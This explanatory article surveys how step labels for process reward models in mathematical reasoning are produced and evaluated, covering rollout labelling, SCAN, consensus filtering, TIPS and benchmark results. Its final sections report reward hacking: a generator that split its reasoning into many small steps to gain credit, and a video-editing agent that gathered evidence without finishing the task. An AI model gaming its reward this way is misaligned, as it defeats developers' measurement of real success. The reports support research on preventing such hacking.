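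A limit on rollout length can also cause good reasoning to fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run in which every response failed because a 256-token limit cut it off. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of responses were cut off, and the average reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3.

A length limit affects early steps most because their rollouts are longest. The same limit may leave plenty of room for rollouts from step 8 but cut off most rollouts from step 1. A pipeline should therefore record whether each rollout finished. Excluding unfinished rollouts could bias the estimate, because rollouts are often longer when the completer is doing badly. It is safer to raise the limit and rerun them, or to leave the step unlabelled.

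### Where rollouts place the first error

In *SCAN*, Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels with the human labels in *ProcessBench*. The four completers were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each completer ran eight rollouts per step, and the researchers treated the first step with no successful rollouts as the detected error. Each completer also attempted every question 16 times from scratch. The fraction of these attempts that succeeded is its base rate on that question, which the paper calls "self-confidence".

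If the detected error comes before the true one, the completer has failed from a valid prefix, and if it comes after, the completer has recovered from an invalid one. Errors placed too early were concentrated on questions with low base rates, as expected if the completer wasn't good enough. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as completer, errors placed too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, which the team attributed to its stronger ability to correct mistakes. They were spread more evenly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

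The labels were most reliable on questions with high base rates. Although many of Qwen's late errors came from these questions, most of the correctly located errors did too, which made the share of wrong labels lower on them.

When the rollouts misplaced an error on questions with a base rate of at least 0.75, they usually put it near the true error, and more often after it than before. Solutions in which the rollouts found no error were more likely to be flawless if the completer usually solved the question.

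By the team's measure, ordinary rollout labelling produced noisy data for 56.2% of the *ProcessBench* solutions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 51.8% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team's remedies reduced these figures to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. Llama probably ended up with the lower figure because the method favours questions with high base rates, where Qwen's late errors are concentrated. Removing hard questions mainly reduces false negatives.

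### How SCAN changes the labels

*SCAN* first decides which solutions need rollouts. The generator writes 64 or 128 solutions per question, which also gives its base rate. The same model serves as the completer, so the completer's base rate needs no separate test. The method runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers, and only for questions whose base rate is above a cut-off. For those questions, it uses solutions with right answers as positive examples without rollouts, which saves 80 rollouts for a ten-step solution. Any mistakes in those solutions become false positives, a limitation the team acknowledges.

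For a wrong solution, the method tests the steps in order and stops at the first one with no successes. It then adjusts the labels just before that step, because the true error is often nearby. Let $b$ be the base rate and $e$ the position of the detected error. The label of step $t$ is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t < e-2,\\ \min\left(\dfrac{K_t/N}{b},\,1\right) & \text{if } e-2 \le t \le e. \end{cases}$$

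The step detected as the error gets a label of 0 because none of its rollouts succeeded. The two steps before it get soft labels relative to the base rate, and earlier steps keep their hard labels of 1.

In the pens example, the mistake is in step 2, but the hard labels put it at step 3. If the completer's base rate is 0.9, step 1 gets a label of 0.97 and step 2 gets 0.28, so the invalid step no longer counts as fully correct, while the valid step before it keeps a label close to 1.

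Dividing by the base rate also helps keep valid steps in harder questions from getting low labels. Suppose a completer solves a question one time in four and succeeds in two of eight rollouts after a valid step. The ordinary soft label is 0.25, but the adjusted label is 1 because the step has not reduced the chance of success. The adjustment makes labels from completers of different strength easier to combine.

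Neither adjustment can correct a false negative under the usual hard label, since zero divided by any base rate is still zero. A false zero can also lower the labels of the two valid steps before it. The base-rate cut-off does protect against false zeros, by leaving out the questions most likely to produce them.

The two-step window was a compromise. With no window, the method uses only hard labels, and with a window as long as the solution, it uses only soft ones. The team found that both extremes made training noisier. They chose the window length partly by its results on *ProcessBench*, which was also their main test of error-finding, so the reported score may be slightly too high.

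### The results and their baselines

The team built a base dataset of 101,000 solutions to questions from the MATH training set, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as both generator and completer. For a larger dataset of 197,000 solutions, they added data from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each dataset. The table compares average F1 on *ProcessBench*.

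| Model or training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted to find errors | 19.9 |
| PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data | 28.9 |
| PRM trained on human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| PRM trained on the base dataset | 56.8 |
| PRM trained on the larger dataset | 59.1 |

*SCAN* reports a headline improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but the starting score is from a model with no PRM training. The improvement therefore includes the benefit of training on step labels as well as the benefit of cleaning them. A fairer comparison used about 100,000 samples with and without the cleaning, both also filtered with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. F1 was 60.8 with the cleaned labels and 52.5 without, so cleaning raised F1 by about eight points in that setting.

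In the other headline result, labelling used only 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labelling. That figure is for the 1.5-billion-parameter completer, so it probably applies to the base dataset, with its F1 of 56.8. Producing the base dataset took 174 GPU hours, or about six seconds per solution, and the larger dataset took 375 GPU hours in total.

Even after cleaning, the PRM was unreliable on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the larger dataset accepted only 53.1% of flawless solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 86.3%. The first PRM located more of the errors, 37.8% against 29.8%, but the two had almost the same F1. The first PRM may have rejected so many flawless solutions because false negatives remained in its training data, or because valid steps had soft labels below 1.

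In Best-of-8 selection from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, the same PRM averaged 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for the PRM trained on human labels and 68.7% for majority voting. The team also checked 60 *ProcessBench* samples, 20 of each error type. The PRM was right on 15 of the calculation errors, but only 9 of the logical errors and 10 of the conceptual ones.

### Dropping questions that are too hard or too easy

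The OmegaPRM filter drops any of the 12,000 training questions that the completer solved in all or none of 32 attempts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* explains that a valid prefix may never lead to a correct rollout if the question is too hard, and that the completer may succeed despite a wrong step if the question is too easy.

This filter removes only the extremes. A question with success rate $p$ stays in the dataset with probability

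$$1-p^{32}-(1-p)^{32}.$$

At $p = 0.05$, the filter keeps the question 81% of the time. If a valid first step leaves the success rate at 0.05, all eight rollouts from that step fail 66% of the time. The filter therefore does little to prevent false negatives on questions that are hard but not impossible for the completer. Requiring a base rate of at least 0.3 would reduce the chance of all eight rollouts failing to 6% for a valid step that leaves the success rate at 0.3, but it would remove many more questions.

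The filter also removes many questions whose reference answers are wrong or can't be parsed by the matcher. The pipeline treats these questions as impossible even when the completer solves them. *SCAN* reports that adding some synthetic mathematics problems made the PRM significantly worse, and suggests that unsolvable problems or incorrect reference answers may be the cause.

The filter narrows the range of difficulty in the training data. It removes the questions that this completer cannot solve, so a PRM trained on the rest has few examples of reasoning at or beyond the completer's limit. The training data therefore won't represent a stronger generator's solutions to harder problems well. Dropping the easiest questions removes fewer useful examples of errors, since the completer rarely gets those questions wrong. Anyone using this filter should report how many questions it removed at each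 end and test the PRM separately on hard problems.

### Choosing a completer

When a weak completer fails after a valid step, that step is wrongly labelled incorrect. Using a strong completer can instead produce false positives, because it reaches the right answer despite invalid steps. *SCAN* concludes that the completer's ability should match the difficulty of the questions. *Math-Shepherd* found that larger completers gave better labels on grade-school problems, but this may not hold for other models or harder questions.

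Xie and colleagues' comparison of seven completers shows why overall accuracy is a poor basis for this choice. The table gives the two kinds of correct label separately, each as a share of all steps in the test set, using the same interpretation of their F1 scores as in the previous section.

| Qwen2.5 completer | Wrong steps labelled 0 | Valid steps labelled 1 | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
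| Math 1.5B, base model | 40% | 26% | 66% |
| Math 7B Instruct | 34% | 32% | 66% |
| General 7B Instruct | 21% | 40% | 61% |
| General 32B Instruct | 22% | 41% | 63% |

The 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter models have similar accuracy, but the smaller one rejects far more of the wrong steps and far more of the valid ones. Size doesn't fully explain this difference, because the general 7-billion-parameter model behaves more like the 32-billion-parameter model than like the mathematics model of its own size. Training may affect how readily a completer abandons a faulty prefix, so testing problem-solving ability alone won't identify the best completer.

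A practical way to choose a completer is to measure how often each candidate succeeds after valid prefixes, especially early ones, and how often it succeeds after a known first error. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.02, eight rollouts give a hard label of 1 to 98% of the valid steps and 15% of the invalid ones. A stronger completer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 gives a 1 to nearly every valid step, but also to 94% of the invalid ones.

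A dataset that ranges from grade-school to Olympiad problems may need more than one completer. A small model can label the easy questions and a larger one the hard questions, with each tested on the questions it will label. Running more rollouts with the small model can also work, but only if it occasionally solves the hard questions.

### Auditing a sample before scaling up

Estimating the two rates requires some solutions with trusted human labels. This audit sample should cover the full range of difficulty and come from the unfiltered data, so that it includes solutions the filter would remove. Annotators should mark the first error without seeing the rollout labels. At least two people should label each solution independently and then resolve their disagreements.

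The auditor then calculates two error rates, the share of valid steps that get a 0 and the share of first errors that get a 1. If the true error rate is around 20%, about 250 independent steps give a 95% confidence interval of roughly five percentage points either way. Steps from the same solution are not independent, so it is best to sample several hundred solutions and take one valid step from each, plus the first error if there is one.

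The position of the detected error often points to a cause.

| Rollout result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No successes on a question, but some rollouts reach the right answer | Matcher or reference answer | Correct the answer check and recount |
| Many rollouts stop at the length limit | Limit too short | Raise it and rerun |
| Error too early, low base rate | Completer too weak | A stronger completer or more rollouts |
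| Error too early, high base rate | Bad luck or an unusual valid method | More rollouts from that step |
| Error too late | Completer repairs mistakes | Another completer, stricter labels or a judge |

Reading a few failed rollouts from each group is worth the time because a bad matcher and a weak completer can produce the same counts.

Human labels contain mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. If that rate applied to the test set used by Xie and colleagues, and the human and rollout errors were independent, a rollout label with accuracy $a$ would match the human label with probability

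$$0.8a + 0.2(1-a).$$

The best agreement of 66.5% would then correspond to an accuracy of about 78% for the rollout labels. They would still be wrong more than a fifth of the time, but part of the measured disagreement would come from annotators' mistakes.

Very high agreement between annotators is also worth checking. In Xin's study, two people agreed on all 200 answers they both labelled. Xin calls this atypical for a task with ambiguous cases and leaves readers to judge it. Step labels usually involve more judgment than final answers, so perfect agreement on them would be even more surprising.

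If the audit leads to a new completer, threshold or filter, the auditor should test it on solutions that weren't used to choose it. *ProcessBench* is convenient for a first comparison, but a team that uses it to tune its labels needs another benchmark to evaluate the finished PRM.

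## How well reward models trained on rollout labels find errors

To compare sources of step labels, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. For two of them, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions, once with eight rollouts per step and once with a judge, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked the steps in order. The other two were public, with 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K and the 440,000 samples of the *Math-Shepherd* data. The table gives F1 on each part of *ProcessBench* and average accuracy in Best-of-8 selection.

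| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* rollouts | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| The team's rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge, same solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Only the two middle rows share the same solutions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the labels. The human-labelled samples differ in several ways, but the differences mostly put the PRM trained on them at a disadvantage. It had less than a third as many samples as the team's rollout dataset, all for MATH problems, yet it found errors best on the two Olympiad-level sources.

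Rollout labels gave the best result on grade-school problems but a very poor one on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the team's rollouts located 12.7% of the first errors and passed only 41.3% of the error-free solutions, compared with 24.7% and 97.1% with the judge's labels. Scoring valid early steps too low would explain both weaknesses, because the PRM would then reject error-free solutions and mark the first error too early in flawed ones. False negatives in the training labels, which are most common on hard problems, would cause these low scores.

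Increasing the rollout dataset from 860,000 to 3 million samples raised average F1 only from 40.1 to 40.2. The judge's labels also have limits. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on *ProcessBench* when prompted directly, about 15 points more than the PRM trained on its labels.

### Why selection reverses the order

In Best-of-8 selection, the PRM trained on the team's rollouts ranked first of the four and the human-labelled PRM ranked third, though none beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to Best-of-8 giving credit for a correct final answer even when the reasoning is flawed. Suppose seven of eight solutions reach wrong answers, and the eighth reaches the right answer after an unjustified step. A PRM that misses the unjustified step can pick the eighth solution and get full credit, while one that detects it gives that solution a low score and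 may instead pick a wrong answer whose error it missed.

A flawless solution has the right answer, so a perfect error detector would avoid this problem if at least one of the eight solutions were flawless. But real PRMs miss errors, and on hard problems all eight solutions may contain errors.

The team tested the explanation on the 521 *ProcessBench* solutions that have right answers but contain wrong steps. The PRM trained on the team's rollout labels found the error in 22.2% of them, compared with 26.2% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels and 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the error in 3.8%. These averages give the four problem sources equal weight, although GSM8K supplied only seven of the solutions. If every solution counts equally, the PRM trained on human labels found the error in about 33%.

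The reversal is fragile. More than two thirds of the rollout-trained PRM's one-point lead over the human-labelled PRM comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math, where the rollout-trained PRM scored 41.9% and the human-labelled PRM 37.1%. The lead also depends on how step scores are combined. It grows to 2.0 points when each response is judged by its last step's score, but the human-labelled PRM leads by 1.5 points when each is judged by its lowest step score. The result is stronger evidence that Best-of-8 hardly distinguishes these PRMs than that rollout labels are better for selection.

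Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model trained to score whole solutions, was much worse at finding errors than the best PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained, but almost as good at selecting solutions. Its F1 on *ProcessBench* was 38.9, against 78.3 for the PRM, which also had 72 billion parameters. Its Best-of-8 accuracy was 68.9%, against 69.3% for the PRM. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem on a different set of benchmarks, the outcome model was ahead, with 60.5% against 59.2%.

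Some PRMs also behave like outcome models when they choose between solutions. Zhang and colleagues recorded which step had the lowest score in the solutions that each of eleven PRMs had chosen. For four of the PRMs, the final step scored lowest in more than 40% of these solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score strongly affects both the product and the minimum of the step scores, so these PRMs' choices were based largely on the answer's score.

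Rollout labels alone do not cause this. The original *Math-Shepherd* PRM put its lowest score on the final step in 44.5% of the chosen solutions, but the PRM that the team trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data did so in only 9.8%. Two other rollout-trained PRMs did so in 9.1% and 17.3%, below the 26.8% for the PRM trained on human labels. The highest figures, 52.9% and 54.6%, came from two versions of EurusPRM, which derives its step scores from a model trained on outcome labels.

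### Earlier claims to beat human labels

*Math-Shepherd* and the OmegaPRM paper both reported that their PRMs beat one trained on PRM800K. Those results don't contradict the *ProcessBench* scores, because both comparisons measured how often the PRM led to a right final answer, not whether it could locate an error. The human-labelled solutions in PRM800K also came from a different generator, GPT-4, which may have put the PRM trained on them at a disadvantage.

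Zhang and colleagues' table compares the two public datasets more fairly, because the same base model was trained on each and neither dataset contains solutions by the generator under test. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data did no better even at selecting solutions (64.3%, against 64.9% for the model trained on human labels), and its F1 was only about half as high.

### Keeping solutions on which two methods agree

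Zhang and colleagues' remedy, *consensus filtering*, keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on them had an F1 of 46.3, compared with 40.1 for one trained on all the rollout labels and 46.5 for one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed, at 65.7%.

Agreement is informative because the two methods make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the rollouts locate the first error correctly half the time and the judge 60% of the time, and each otherwise picks one of five wrong positions at random. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right position in 30% of cases and on the same wrong one in 4%. The filter would keep about a third of the solutions, and 88% of those would have the right label. In practice the mistakes are probably correlated, since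 both methods do worse on hard problems, so the improvement would be smaller.

The filter reduces the training data needed but not the labelling compute, because it needs both kinds of label for every solution, including those it discards. At this scale it also did no better than the judge's labels alone. The larger gain described earlier, from 40.2 to 66.5 with hard labels, came from filtering the 3 million samples. The team didn't train a PRM on the judge's labels alone at that scale, so it isn't clear how much the rollouts contributed.

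The team's released PRMs use consensus filtering and scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. They found the error in 53.9% and 58.1%, respectively, of the solutions with right answers but wrong steps. The smaller PRM also beat the majority vote on all seven selection benchmarks, by 1.4 points on average. But when it chose among solutions from a 72-billion-parameter generator, it scored 69.9% and the vote scored 70.2%.

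### Training without rollouts in 2026

Three methods published between May and September 2026 train PRMs without any rollout labels. They differ in what they use instead.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from May, needs neither step labels nor reference answers. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are those probabilities after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

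$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

For example, if the model assigns probability 0.9 to a plus sign after step 1 and 0.7 to a minus sign after step 2, the score for an error at step 2 is $\log(0.9 \times 0.7)$. The method puts several marked solutions in one prompt, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and trains a PRM to choose error positions with high joint scores. The joint score can be misleadingly high when every solution has its error at the same position, so the method corrects for this.

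The resulting PRM, built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged an F1 of about 48 on *ProcessBench*. The same Qwen model averaged about 37 when it scored each solution separately without the extra training. The paper compares its unsupervised PRM with rollout-trained ones only in Best-of-8 selection, where they were almost tied. The unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1%, three rollout-trained PRMs averaged 60.0% to 60.4%, and a PRM trained from the same base model on human labels averaged 60.0%.

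In a June paper, Jia and colleagues used the solutions in the *Math-Shepherd* dataset without the rollout labels, keeping only whether each final answer was right. Their method, described earlier, learns which steps are responsible for a wrong answer. It reached an F1 of 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. PRMs trained on the same base model scored 27.8 with *Math-Shepherd*'s method, 29.1 with *SCAN*'s and 30.8 with OmegaPRM's.

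PQM, a stronger baseline, came much closer with a score of 38.1. It trains a PRM to rank steps and uses rollouts to estimate where the first error is. It beat the new method on both Olympiad-level sources, by 2.3 points on OlympiadBench and 4.6 on Omni-MATH. The new method, which avoids rollouts, therefore had a clear advantage over ordinary rollout labels but only a small one over PQM, the best rollout-based baseline.

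The ranking changed again when the PRMs had to choose among solutions to MATH500 problems. Jia and colleagues' PRM chose a right answer 55.2% of the time, averaged over three generators and pools of 8, 32 and 64 solutions. The PRM trained with *Math-Shepherd*'s method did so 53.8% of the time, and PQM, which was much better at finding errors, 52.0%.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method still trails PRMs trained on human step labels. In a separate experiment with PRM800K, they used the human step labels to derive one label per solution, which showed whether the reasoning contained an error. A model trained on these labels alone came close to a PRM trained on every step label. Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning may therefore be a larger obstacle for the method than the lack of step labels.

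The highest-scoring of the three methods is TIPS, from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026). TIPS trains a language model to write an analysis of a solution, then a label for each step, and finally a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same input and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Responses that check the steps carefully should reach the right verdict more often, so training should reinforce careful checking.

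TIPS needed only 3,200 solutions with known outcomes. The table compares its F1 scores with those of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models before training and with those of a PRM that Fan and colleagues trained using *SCAN*'s rollout method.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, prompted | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
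| Instruct model, *SCAN* | 81.3 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| Instruct model, TIPS | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Thinking model, prompted | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Thinking model, TIPS | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

Training on rollout labels improved the Instruct model on grade-school problems, but it did worse than the untrained model on Olympiad-level ones. The drop may be partly because the *SCAN* PRM outputs scores directly, while the prompted model writes an analysis first. Two older rollout-trained PRMs in the same comparison scored 26.6 and 28.9. With TIPS, the Thinking model beat prompted GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), but not OpenAI's older o1-mini (87.9).

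*SCAN* scored an F1 of 29.1 in Jia and colleagues' tests and 61.7 here, which shows how much the base model and training solutions matter. Comparing F1 scores from different papers therefore doesn't reliably show which labelling method is better.

Fan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why rewarding the verdict improves the step labels. Let $Z$ be the written analysis, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $R$ the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything, and $P_e$ the error rate of its verdicts. Then

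$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information the analysis adds about the step labels. It must be large if the outcome is hard to see at a glance, the verdicts are usually right, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome.

This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the experiments do. The bound can never exceed one bit, because the outcome has only two values. It is 0.53 bits if the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, 10% of the verdicts are wrong and the steps fully determine the outcome. Locating an error in a ten-step solution can take about 3.5 bits, since there are eleven possible annotations. An analysis could satisfy the bound by showing that an error exists without showing where.

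In one of the team's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly during training, but its F1 on *ProcessBench* peaked early and then fell. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures and stayed stable. Training raised the Instruct model's F1 by 13.9 points with the written analysis, but by only 0.7 points without it.

TIPS takes less computation for labelling but more for each judgment. The Instruct model's responses averaged about 1,800 tokens, whereas an ordinary PRM scores all the steps in one pass over the solution. The extra computation is most worthwhile for finding errors. In Best-of-8 selection, TIPS raised the Thinking model's accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%, although its F1 had risen by 25 points. The *SCAN* PRM reached 69.2% and a majority vote 67.8%.

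### What laboratories use in reinforcement learning

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on its first major reasoning model. It gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to label, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. The third reason was *reward hacking*, in which the generator learns to raise its reward without solving problems better. Retraining the PRM to counter this takes more compute and complicates the pipeline.

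DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers and a required format, both of which a program can check. During this training, an early version of the model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The company still considered PRMs good at reranking solutions and useful for guiding search, and wrote that its failures did not show that the approach could not produce good reasoning models. But *DeepSeek-R1* gives no measurements from the PRM experiments, so readers cannot tell how much of the trouble came from the labels and how much from reward hacking.

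Peiyi Wang, the first author of *Math-Shepherd*, also co-wrote the later DeepSeek report. *Math-Shepherd* found that step rewards improved reinforcement learning, but it used 7-billion-parameter models and relatively little training. Longer training gives a generator more opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, who released the PRMs trained with consensus filtering, list the best way to use PRMs in reinforcement learning as an open question.

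Better labels do not necessarily prevent reward hacking. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes an experiment that trained models using only a PRM's scores as the reward. Training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations when the PRM had been trained on human labels. It continued for the whole run without visible hacking when the PRM was unsupervised but had the same architecture and training solutions. With a general-purpose Qwen model, both PRMs eventually failed. The paper investigates the difference but doesn't fully explain it, and the experiment did not include a PRM trained on rollout labels.

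In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent AI Lab got better results by using a PRM more narrowly. They used the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, whose training labels came partly from rollouts, only to locate the first error in solutions with a wrong final answer. These solutions received a reward of 0.5 for the steps before the first error and 0 afterwards, while correct solutions received 1.

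The team had reason to think those early steps were worth rewarding. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the steps. On eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, the model failed in all 32 attempts but could reach the right answer when it restarted from the correct part of a failed solution.

The table gives average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks after training three Qwen3 models with different rewards.

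| Reward | 4B base | 8B base | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Final answer mixed with average PRM score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Final answer plus credit before the first error | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Mixing the PRM's scores into the reward did worse than ignoring the PRM, but using it to locate errors improved all three models by 1.4 to 1.9 points. This narrower use also limits the damage from the PRM's mistakes, because a correct answer always gets the full reward even if the PRM misjudges the solution. The drawback is that a correct answer reached by bad reasoning also gets the full reward.

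In the first version, the generator learned to hack even this reward by splitting its work into many small steps, which moved more text into the rewarded part before the error. Liu and colleagues then stopped rewarding the last part of the correct prefix, and the number of steps fell again.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026) describes a similar problem with step rewards that came from a judge model instead of rollouts. The judge rewarded a video-editing agent for useful behaviour during training, such as inspecting the footage. After 30 updates, this reward kept rising while success on the task fell, because the agent often used its limited actions to gather evidence and never committed to a result. Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, and the agent kept the useful habits it had learned early in training.
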